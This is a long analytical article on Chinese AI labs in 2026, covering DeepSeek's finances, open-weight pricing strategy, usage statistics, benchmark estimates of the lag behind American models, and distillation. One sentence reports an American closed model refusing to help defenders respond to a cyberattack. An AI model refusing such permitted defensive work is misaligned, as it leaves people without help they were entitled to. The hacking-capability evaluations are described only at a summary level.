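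Sales might keep DeepSeek alive, but it needs investors to pay for the growth that Liang wants. He told the meeting that the purchasing department would have done an excellent job if it managed to spend 20 billion yuan on chips in 2026, which is about $3 billion at the exchange rate Zhang uses. Revenue of $300 million, for example, would cover only a tenth of that, before salaries and electricity.

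Investors can also change what a lab does. ChinaTalk compares Liang with Demis Hassabis, who led the AI lab DeepMind. Hassabis chose to work inside Google rather than spend years raising money. He later complained that he had become just another employee, and he resigned in August 2026. Liang has kept more control. He still owned 67.4 percent of DeepSeek after its latest funding round, according to The Straits Times. But he has to raise money repeatedly for chips that Google could buy from its own profits.

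Zhipu has found a third way to pay for its models. It has kept its university ties and co-hosted a summit on advanced AI with Tsinghua in January 2026, as ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) reports. But it gets most of its income from installations for clients, work that Liang prefers to leave to other companies. This makes Zhipu less dependent on a patron, though its staff have to spend time on what clients want.

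### Helping competitors

A second objection is that a company gains little from inventing something if it then publishes the method. Waves asked Liang in 2024 whether rivals would quickly copy DeepSeek's new attention design. He answered that the company lost nothing by publishing. Researchers take pride in seeing others follow their work, he said, and the respect it brings helps attract more researchers. In 2026 he said he was willing to explain the methods even to direct competitors who had trouble reproducing them.

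Rivals such as Moonshot have benefited from DeepSeek's openness. Liang told the investors that openness had not hurt DeepSeek and might even have helped it. Wu replies that nobody can know what DeepSeek would have earned if it had kept its models closed.

Liang's case depends on how quickly DeepSeek keeps inventing. If it has a new method ready by the time competitors have absorbed the last one, publishing does it little harm. If it slows down, a rival with more chips may gain more from DeepSeek's ideas than DeepSeek does.

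### "We want it all"

In 2024, Waves wrote that DeepSeek was the only one of the seven leading Chinese model start-ups to have given up wanting it all, because it did research without building consumer applications. Two years later, an investor asked Liang how he would balance research with the demands of the stock market. He said DeepSeek could do both, adding, in The Low Down's translation, "we want it all".

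He also said that DeepSeek should focus entirely on a general-purpose agent, starting with one that writes code, while agents for finance or medicine could wait. This is broadly consistent with what he told Waves in 2024, that nothing prevented DeepSeek from building applications if it needed to, provided that research stayed first. He also sees a coding agent as part of the research, because DeepSeek wants its models to be useful to its own staff first and to help them build the next version.

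But building one also means catching up. Liang said that American labs were ahead mainly in high-quality labelled data, the examples and answers that people prepare for training. He thought Chinese labs had been working on this seriously for only about half a year. When he spoke to investors, about half the core researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese lab best known for putting original research first, were labelling data to close the gap.

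## The case for competing on openness and price

Liang told DeepSeek's investors that the company had always meant to give its models away, and that Zhipu's openness was not quite the same. Li and Wen (2026) published his remarks in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* after an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed that the record of the meeting was genuine. Other labs have more commercial reasons for openness. Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen team try to come close to the best American models, release the weights of at least some of their own, and charge far less than American labs.

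*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes what three of its contributors saw in China around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Graylin judged that the Chinese labs' openness had more to do with business than with politics. Openness makes business sense if customers decide that most of their work does not need the world's best model.

### What customers pay

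Artificial Analysis, a model-testing firm, measures the cost of completing the same complex task with different models. In August 2026 the task cost $0.03 on DeepSeek's V4 Flash and $3.15 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Bloomberg reported in the Los Angeles Times. List prices per token differ by less. The Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) compared DeepSeek's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's October prices for input tokens, the text a model reads. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026) also covered output tokens, the text a model writes.

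| What the customer buys | Chinese model | American model | How many times dearer the American model is | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test workload, August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, $0.03 | Claude Fable 5, $3.15 | 105 | Los Angeles Times |
| A million input tokens, October 2026 | DeepSeek's cheapest service, $0.15 | GPT-6.1 Sol, $2 | 13 | The Dong-A Ilbo |
| A million input tokens, October 2026 | DeepSeek's cheapest service, $0.15 | Claude Opus 5.5, $4 | 27 | The Dong-A Ilbo |
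| Input tokens, after DeepSeek made a 75 percent discount permanent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | about 11 | The Decoder |
| Output tokens, after the same discount | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | about 35 | The Decoder |

The difference is a hundredfold partly because the American model in the comparison is expensive. Anthropic's Opus 5 cost about half as much per token as Fable 5, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. But developers often pay less than DeepSeek's list price, because AI agents resend much of the same text at every step, and hosts store that text and charge little for repeats. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* put the price of DeepSeek's newest Flash model on OpenRouter at about $0.0094 per million input tokens, due to this storage and to competition among hosts.

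DeepSeek's V4 Flash is so cheap that people have begun to talk of a "death zone" of models that cost more for the same results or do worse at the same price. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), closed models without a clear lead in ability no longer have a market. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are outside the zone because they are more capable, so their makers can charge more than DeepSeek and still undercut the American labs. In summit remarks translated by ChinaTalk, Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, gave a reason to build such models. He said that intelligence is not like electricity, because tokens from different models are not interchangeable.

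A cheap model can win customers who still use an expensive one. Dermot McGrath, who runs a consultancy in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that when he researches hundreds of companies, he uses Anthropic's Claude Code to write an action plan and a summary brief, then uses DeepSeek to do the research. A few months earlier, he would not have trusted a Chinese model with long tasks.

### Why a company gives its weights away

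Chinese labs need foreign customers because text models earn them little at home. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese consumers and businesses pay for video generation but pay little for chatbots and general assistants, and that a growing share of the labs' revenue comes from abroad. A foreign developer who has never heard of Moonshot can test a Kimi model on real work and adapt it without first signing a contract. If the model does well, the developer may pay Moonshot for access, since few companies can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters themselves.

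Open weights also let other companies serve customers when the lab cannot. Running a model for users takes chips, and Mint reported in 2025 that Chinese companies were finding this harder than training. A few days after Moonshot launched Kimi K2 that July, it publicly acknowledged complaints that the model was very slow. But hosting companies abroad, which could buy Nvidia chips more easily, could also offer K2. The lab gains users it could not have served, although the host collects the payment. Some labs keep a short head start. Zhipu offered GLM-5.2 to subscribers three days before it released the weights, and Moonshot waited eleven days with K3.

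Alibaba has used free models to influence what developers get used to working with. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, told the same summit in January 2026 that his team had built a 1.8-billion-parameter model for its own experiments. He thought it was almost unusable, but a younger colleague persuaded him to release it because many students had too few chips to experiment with anything larger. Phone makers later asked for a model about twice that size. The team also added more languages after friends in South Korea and Pakistan complained that Qwen did not work in theirs. Qwen3 supports 119 languages and dialects.

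Developers who have built on a model have a reason to stay with its next version. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. By the summer of 2026, developers had published 151,448 adapted versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. That was 2.6 times the number based on Meta's models, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research (2026). Alibaba can profit from this wide use through its cloud business, whose customers Lin's team also serves.

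These habits can change quickly, however. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Meta's models were the basis for 44 percent of new adaptations in August 2024 and 11 percent in February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. A Chinese lab could lose its lead among developers as fast as Meta did.

A customer who holds the weights also has less need to trust a little-known company. The customer can run the model on its own servers, without sending data to China, and keep using it if the maker raises its prices or goes out of business. Open weights can also be useful when a closed model's maker has restricted it. Graylin and colleagues recount that when Hugging Face suffered a cyberattack involving an OpenAI model in the summer of 2026, defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American closed model refused to help.

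Governments can still disrupt the strategy. Washington threatened sanctions after Moonshot released K3. Chinese companies planning to expand abroad often resist state investment because it may put off foreign customers, but the state's AI fund already owns part of DeepSeek. Reuters and the Financial Times reported in July that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced models, though lab leaders told Graylin that no official had pressed them to close their weights.

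### How widely people use the models

Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026, users had downloaded the Chinese models 1.15 billion times and the American ones 723 million times. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads and all other Chinese labs for about 208 million, so Chinese labs lead only because of Alibaba.

These figures count any request for a model's files as a download. Automated tests and bots can request a small model repeatedly, while a company that copies a large one to its own servers may count once, however many people use it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters made up about three quarters of the downloads. The count therefore favours Qwen's many small models and is a poor guide to the use of large ones like Kimi K3. Lambert and Brand compared large models with others of similar size and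 found that DeepSeek V3.2 and Zhipu's GLM 4.7 had far fewer downloads than usual, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the usual number.

Later totals are higher and harder to compare. Hugging Face counted about 2 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 by August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) from CCPIT, China's trade promotion council. Alibaba claims more than 3 billion downloads across all sites. CCPIT described that figure as a cumulative total, but Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba reached it in six months.

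OpenRouter, which records model use, processed 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, including 111 trillion by Chinese models and 19 trillion by American models, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). The other 80 trillion are unaccounted for, probably because the Chinese and American totals cover only the most heavily used models.

The Chinese lead is much smaller when measured in requests instead of tokens. For the week of 5 to 11 October, Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reported 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones. The Dong-A Ilbo reported that Chinese companies received about 48 percent of developers' requests that week, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40.3 percent.

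Free offers raise the Chinese token count too. Later in October, a free version of MiniMax's M3.1 Flash ranked third with 13.7 trillion tokens, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash-1017 model tops global weekly usage rankings*. OpenRouter's count also excludes requests that developers send directly to a lab or through a large cloud provider, and anything people type into a chat app. It probably misses much of the use of American models, and it misses a great deal of Chinese use, including ByteDance's chatbot Doubao.

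### What the strategy earns

Open models have a much smaller share of spending than of usage. Vercel, an American cloud company, runs a gateway that connects its customers' applications to many models. TechCentral.ie reported that in August 2026, open-weight models from all countries processed 56 percent of the gateway's tokens but accounted for 14 percent of the spending. A token from a closed model therefore cost nearly eight times as much on average. Anthropic alone received 64 percent of the spending.

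Open models' share of spending is also rising, from under 4 percent in June, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). But American companies can sell cheaper models too, and the Dong-A Ilbo reported that they were doing so in response to Chinese prices. Most teams using Fable 5 cut back on it in August, and more of them moved to Anthropic's own Opus 5 than to other models. Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI told Bloomberg that without Chinese competition OpenAI and Anthropic "would be laughing all the way to the bank".

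Liang argues that a lab can publish its weights without losing revenue if it keeps its profit moderate. DeepSeek sets its prices to recover the cost of its equipment in ten months, which he described as a sixfold profit. The two figures are consistent if the equipment lasts about five years, since it would then bring in six times what it cost. He said that if DeepSeek aimed for a hundredfold profit, another company could undercut it by hosting the same model for a twentyfold profit. He thought outside hosts could make no profit at DeepSeek's actual price because their costs were higher.

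For that to be true, an outside host would have to spend several times as much as DeepSeek on equipment for the same amount of work. This is possible, because DeepSeek knows its own models best and many hosts rent their chips from companies that also want a profit. But DonanımHaber found more than 40 providers offering DeepSeek's newest Flash model on OpenRouter. Some may be losing money to attract customers, but probably not all of them are. Liang spoke in May, and Global Times reported that DeepSeek raised the prices of its flagship models considerably in mid-August. That increase may have made room for other hosts.

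He also told the investors that demand hardly depended on price any more. He said DeepSeek could charge twice as much and customers would use almost as many tokens, while a further cut would bring little new use. DeepSeek still led OpenRouter's ranking after the August price increase, which fits his view, although its leading model there was the cheap V4.1 Flash. If he is right, the price war among Chinese labs mostly moves customers from one lab to another. Rob Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said the companies were trapped in it and were putting market share ahead of profit.

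Thin profits leave less money for research. According to the summary of the meeting in 虎嗅, Liang thought that $1 billion in yearly revenue would cover all of DeepSeek's costs, including research. That figure almost certainly excludes the 20 billion yuan of chips he hoped to buy in 2026, which cost about three times as much. Having more users also leaves fewer chips for research. Lin said that serving customers took the vast majority of his team's compute, whereas American labs put a huge amount of theirs into the next generation of models.

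Alibaba has responded to the problem by keeping its strongest models closed while giving away hundreds of others. Lab leaders told Graylin that this was a business decision, not a technical or political one. If Alibaba released its best model, other cloud companies could sell it too, whereas a small free model brings developers to Qwen at little cost. This is evidence against releasing every model, because the company that has gained the most users from openness does not think it makes business sense for all of them. Liang takes the opposite position in ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), saying that DeepSeek will release even its strongest model because he sees no benefit in closing it, and that his only worry about others using it is that they might not manage to run it.

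### Too many model makers?

Liang complains that too many Chinese companies train base models and repeat one another's work. His complaint applies especially to labs that sell open models, because their products are similar, customers can switch easily, and each company pays for its own training runs. If ten labs split the country's chips evenly, none of them can train as large a model as one lab could with all the chips.

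Gul sees this crowded field as an advantage. If one or two Chinese companies fail, he argues, others will keep China near the front, and foreign observers cannot easily predict which company will produce the next strong model. He points to Meituan, which reached OpenRouter's top three within weeks of releasing LongCat-2.0, a model it trained entirely on Chinese chips. He thinks no single Chinese company may ever beat OpenAI or Anthropic at everything, but different ones may beat them at different things.

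Gul and Liang are mostly talking about different things. Gul describes how hard it would be to stop China as a country, while a company like Moonshot has to compete with all those rivals and their prices. Openness also reduces some of the waste Liang describes, since Moonshot could build on DeepSeek's methods without rediscovering them, but it cannot remove the cost of training many similar models.

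The field has already begun to shrink. Graylin saw far fewer models on display in Shanghai in 2026 than the more than 100 shown the year before. Newcomers such as Xiaomi and Meituan can enter the field because their other businesses fund their models. A start-up that depends on selling tokens has more to lose from a long price war than these companies do.

### ByteDance and video

ByteDance faces weaker American competition in video generation. OpenAI shelved Sora, its video model, because it cost so much to run, and Bloomberg described ByteDance's Seedance as ahead of all its rivals. ByteDance has also competed on price, and Lea put its prices at 99 percent below market rates.

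The quality of Seedance's videos has also caused problems for ByteDance. Early in 2026, a realistic clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise fighting, made with Seedance, spread widely online. Gul recounts that major film studios threatened legal action, American senators called for ByteDance to shut the model down, and the company paused its worldwide release. A low price does not help a lab that competes in video deal with objections from copyright owners.

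ByteDance has adopted only the pricing half of the strategy, since most of its models are closed. Video is also one of the few kinds of AI that Chinese customers pay for, which has attracted other companies. Kuaishou's video generator Kling recently raised $2.8 billion in a funding round that included Alibaba and Tencent. MiniMax competes in video too, but it has no larger company to cover its losses if it tries to match ByteDance's prices.

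## How far behind the Chinese labs are

Video is an exception to the American lead. In language models, American labs led most tests in 2026, but estimates of their lead ranged from about two to ten months, and from 3 to 28 percent. The gap changed during the year, but much of the spread comes from what the testers measured and how they turned the results into a single number.

### Months, points and percentages

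Testers measure the gap in months by finding the earliest American model that scored about as well as a Chinese one and counting the time between their releases. A gap in points is the difference between an American and a Chinese model's scores on an index, which combines many tests into one number. Dividing that difference by the American model's score gives a percentage.

The same data can give the gap in points, percent or months. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro 52 points and the leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 60, which put DeepSeek 8 points, or 13 percent, behind. The gap in months looked small because Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached V4 Pro's level only in February. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, converts the index scores into a lag of 2.2 months, the shortest on record and down from almost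 10 months for DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024.

On 1 May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind. CAISI uses a method from school examinations to estimate an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question. A model of ability θ has a 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)) chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty δ, so its chance is even when the two are equal. CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten.

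V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 460-point difference multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

Most of this gap came from a few fields. V4 Pro nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics, but it scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79 on a set of abstract puzzles and 44 percent to 78 on PortBench, an unpublished programming test. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro was level with American models only two months older. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to stay ahead of China, but it committed to its tests before seeing the results.

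Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the lag in hacking skills to estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download a model that hacks as well as today's best closed models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks of varying difficulty and several simulated computer networks. Attacking one of these networks takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four to seven months before it. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

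CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. The table shows each method's estimate of the gap, in months, between these two Chinese models and their American equivalents.

| Basis of the estimate | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The makers' own results | about 2 | 2 or less (coding only) | CAISI |
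| Artificial Analysis' index | 2.2 | 3.4 | yaroslavvb |
| Short hacking tasks | 5 | 4 | UK AISI |
| Long simulated attacks | more than 7 | just under 7 | UK AISI |
| Several fields, including unpublished tests | about 8 | about 6 | CAISI |

GLM-5.2 was a stronger model than V4 Pro, but it lagged further behind American models on Artificial Analysis' index because American labs had released better models in the meantime. A Chinese lab therefore had to improve a good deal just to keep its lag from growing.

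Percentages are the least reliable of the three measures because they depend on where a scale begins. The research institute Epoch AI scored GPT-5.5 at 158 on its index and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 at 152, a difference of 4 percent. But GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126, so three years of fast progress amounted to only about 25 percent on this scale. On Artificial Analysis' index, GPT-5.5 scored 60 and Kimi K2.6 scored 54, a difference of 10 percent.

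In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months and 7 points. Most testers also compare open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. Both methods give similar results because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored higher than Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Plus.

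### Where the 3 percent comes from

In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* reported that the best Chinese models trailed their American rivals by around 3 percent, the smallest gap on record. The figure came from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which had put the gap at 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May.

The 3 percent gap reported in Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* comes from one benchmark, LiveBench. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model scored 83.4, a difference of 2.3 points, or 2.8 percent of Anthropic's score. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and only three of the 15 models in the ranking were Chinese.

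When both models score this high, a small percentage difference in their scores can hide a larger one in the marks they lost. If the scores are marks out of 100, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's lost about 14 percent more. The gap may have narrowed since the start of the year, but this comparison covers only LiveBench.

Less than three weeks after China Daily's article, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of its index. DeepSeek's updated V4.1 Flash scored 32 and was now 45 percent behind the leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58.

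China Daily also cited Stanford's AI Index, which put the American lead at 2.7 percent in March and called the gap "effectively closed". The same article quoted Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a Chinese government research academy, who thought Chinese models were comparable in basic abilities but weaker in difficult reasoning and tool use. His view is closer to CAISI's results than to the headline.

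### Tests that labs can prepare for

Chinese models tend to do better on tests with public questions. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind American ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese labs "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to.

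Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested the models on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 87 percent. The gap was wider on the unpublished PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Opus 4.8 scored 61. GLM-5.2 was also well below the older Opus 4.6 on that test.

Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads AI research at Tencent, said in a January 2026 summit discussion translated by ChinaTalk that China gives a lot of weight to rankings and scores. He praised DeepSeek for paying more attention to how a model feels in real use.

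Results for Kimi K3 diverged widely within a week. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026, seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The next day, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten both American models in the evaluator Arena's ranking for building web pages and apps.

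On 23 July 2026, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their first results for K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It did clearly better than GLM-5.2, which had reached step 11. On a separate test of 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

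### How the gap moved in the autumn

Kimi K3 fell from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis' index between July and mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models, according to The Korea Times. The model itself was no worse, so its rank reflects how crowded the top of the index is more than how far K3 is behind the leaders.

In October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index so that tests with secret questions or answers made up 60 percent of it. On the new version, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 12 points behind the leader. The gap on the previous version had been 3 points. GLM-5.3 scored 32 on the new version, less than Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It had scored 60 on an older version in August, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*.

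This is consistent with the idea that Chinese labs tune their models to public tests. But the new index also contains harder questions, which separate strong models that score similarly on easier ones. On a set of scientific research tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 63 percent. But K3.1 Pro ranked first on one of the nine tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

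The gap also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting, which cost $10.04 per task, and 35 at a low setting, which cost $0.98. The lower score was 11 points below K3.1 Pro's.

By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 65 points to K3.1 Pro's 47, according to Tom's Hardware. A new American model had widened the gap from 12 points to 18 in a month. Mozilla had estimated in September that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware projected that tighter rules on chips and distillation could stretch the lag to nine months.

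The same article, citing Epoch AI, described GLM-5.3 as six to seven months behind Opus 5.5 in intelligence, but Epoch AI's figure covers only hacking skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October that GLM-5.3's score on an index of cybersecurity tests matched that of the best closed models six to seven months earlier. In July, UK AISI had estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, but the two estimates used different tests, so they do not show that the lag grew.

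### Why a constant lag can be a growing gap

The capability gap that a lag in months represents depends on how fast AI improves. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this time was doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached up to 27 hours.

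Suppose a Chinese model is seven months behind. If task length doubles every 3.6 months, that lag is about 1.9 doublings, or a nearly fourfold difference. When the American model can handle a 27-hour task, the Chinese one can handle about seven hours. If task length doubled only every seven months, the same lag would mean a twofold difference, or 13.5 hours against 27. The table uses the faster rate and assumes the lag never changes, so it illustrates the arithmetic and is not a forecast.

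| Time | American model | Chinese model, seven months behind | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 27 hours | 7 hours | 20 hours |
| 7 months later | 104 hours | 27 hours | 77 hours |
| 14 months later | 400 hours | 104 hours | 296 hours |

The American model handles tasks nearly four times as long at every point, but the difference in hours keeps growing. If progress speeds up while the lag stays the same, the ratio grows too. UK AISI's estimate of the lag fell from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. At the midpoints of those ranges, an eight-month lag is a 2.2-fold difference if task length doubles every seven months, while a 5.5-month lag is a 2.9-fold difference if it doubles every 3.6 months. If hacking skills sped up in that way, the Chinese models fell further behind in ability even though the lag shortened.

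There is little direct evidence of how long a task Chinese models can handle. According to *How far behind are open models*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, the last Chinese model METR had tested by spring 2026 was Kimi K2, from November 2025. It managed tasks of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released more than eight months earlier.

Whether customers notice the difference depends on their work. Yao gave the example of an American employee who earns $200,000 a year and has ten tasks a day. A very good model gets eight or nine right and a weaker one gets five or six. The employee doesn't know which ones will fail and has to check them all, so the employer will pay much more for the better model, which is a problem for a lab that competes on price.

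But a model can become good enough for a job even if others are better. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no one did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. A company with such tasks may gain little from a model that can work alone for 27 hours.

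### Models the public cannot use

All these estimates count from the day a model became available, and American labs do not release everything at once. Anthropic gave only selected users access to Mythos Preview, which UK AISI counts among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80 on PortBench and GLM-5.2 scored 42. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, thezvi writes that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind only if one ignored models of Mythos Preview's class and counted from public release.

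American restrictions on models can narrow the gap for customers outside the United States. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration barred non-Americans from using Fable 5, then the strongest American model, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. Late that month David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said that GLM-5.2 was as good as the models then available from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

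### What insiders think

Two days after Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong, its founder, Tang Jie, warned at the AGI-Next summit in Beijing on 10 January 2026 that "our gap might still be widening". He pointed out that most American models were closed, and said Chinese labs were enjoying their success with open models even though the gap had not narrowed as much as they imagined.

At the same event, the investor Li Guangmi asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. According to the translated transcript, Lin Junyang of Alibaba's Qwen team called the question dangerous and put the chance at 20 percent, which he said was "already very optimistic". The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reported his answer as less than 20 percent.

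Yao thought the probability was quite high. He said Chinese companies quickly reproduce any discovery and often improve on it, as they had done with electric cars. He also thought much of the difference in research culture was a matter of time, since OpenAI started this work in 2022 and Chinese labs in 2023. But when Li asked which company would probably find the next new research direction, Yao named OpenAI. His optimism was mostly about Chinese labs' ability to catch up, and he said it was still unclear whether they could lead.

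Tang sounded more hopeful in June, when Zhipu had just released GLM-5.2. Elon Musk wrote that he expected China to match the current frontier by early 2027, and Tang replied that it would not take that long. He said Zhipu could have a model on a par with Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic had released Fable 5 in early June, so if Zhipu matched it in late December, it would be nearly seven months behind, about the same lag that government testers had already measured. By October, Tang was again listing what China lacked, including high-end chips and more breakthroughs of its own.

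Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI research institute at Tsinghua University, gives the most optimistic estimate. He told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and that the gap had since narrowed to two or three months. His estimate matches the shortest lag on Artificial Analysis' old index, but not the results of the unpublished tests.

Liang Wenfeng's estimate in the leaked transcript was the vaguest, at six months to two years. Six months matches CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, but two years is far longer than any tester found that year. He may have been thinking partly of the gap in originality, which he cares about most, and benchmarks don't measure how much of a model's ability its makers invented.

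## How much was learned from American models

American labs and the US government say that Chinese models got much of their ability from distillation, meaning they were trained on the outputs of Claude, GPT and other American models. If so, Chinese progress depends partly on access to those models, and American labs can slow it by cutting off that access.

### How one model learns from another

In distillation, one model, called the student, trains on answers from another, called the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a small model to solve school arithmetic. The developer asks the teacher how long a printer that prints 18 pages in three minutes needs to print 48. The teacher answers that the printer prints six pages a minute, and that 48 divided by six is eight, so the job takes eight minutes. The developer then trains the student to predict this text one word at a time. If the student gives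 "divided" only a 10 percent chance of coming next, training adjusts its parameters to raise that chance a little. One text changes almost nothing, but after thousands of texts on different problems, the student tends to work out the rate before dividing, even on problems the teacher was never given.

The answer "eight minutes" would have taught it much less. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes training a Meta model with 3 billion parameters in several ways, then testing it on school word problems and harder mathematics.

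| What the student trained on | School problems solved | Harder problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked answers from Gemini 3 Flash | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked answers from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Worked answers greatly improved results on school problems. The untrained student model scored below 1 percent, which suggests it hardly knew how to set out a solution, so part of the gain probably came from learning the format. On harder problems, worked answers beat plain ones by only one to five points. A small model can copy a stronger model's style without gaining all of its abilities.

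American labs have started to hide their models' reasoning because it is so valuable for training other models. According to the newsletter Interconnects, Google probably stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. Hiding the reasoning helps only partly, because the student model in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries.

Distillation also takes very little computing power. According to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), training a model with 8 billion parameters from scratch takes over a million hours on a specialised chip, while distilling one takes less than a thousandth of that. A run that short cannot include pretraining, so somebody must already have paid for the student model to learn language and a great many facts. For a lab such as Moonshot, distillation mainly replaces post-training data that experts would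 otherwise have to write. Liang Wenfeng had about half of DeepSeek's core researchers preparing such data in May 2026.

Distillation doesn't give the student model all of the teacher model's abilities. Trevor Koverko, co-founder of the AI data company Sapien, described it as "transferring selected capabilities into a cheaper, locally controlled system", according to a Reuters report in Military Times. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, conceded in his April accusations against Chinese companies that they could not replicate the full abilities of American models but could sell similar ones for less, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

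Anthropic thinks distilled models learn more than their training examples cover. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports from the company's own research that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the examples hardly mention those subjects, because reasoning ability helps with nearly every task.

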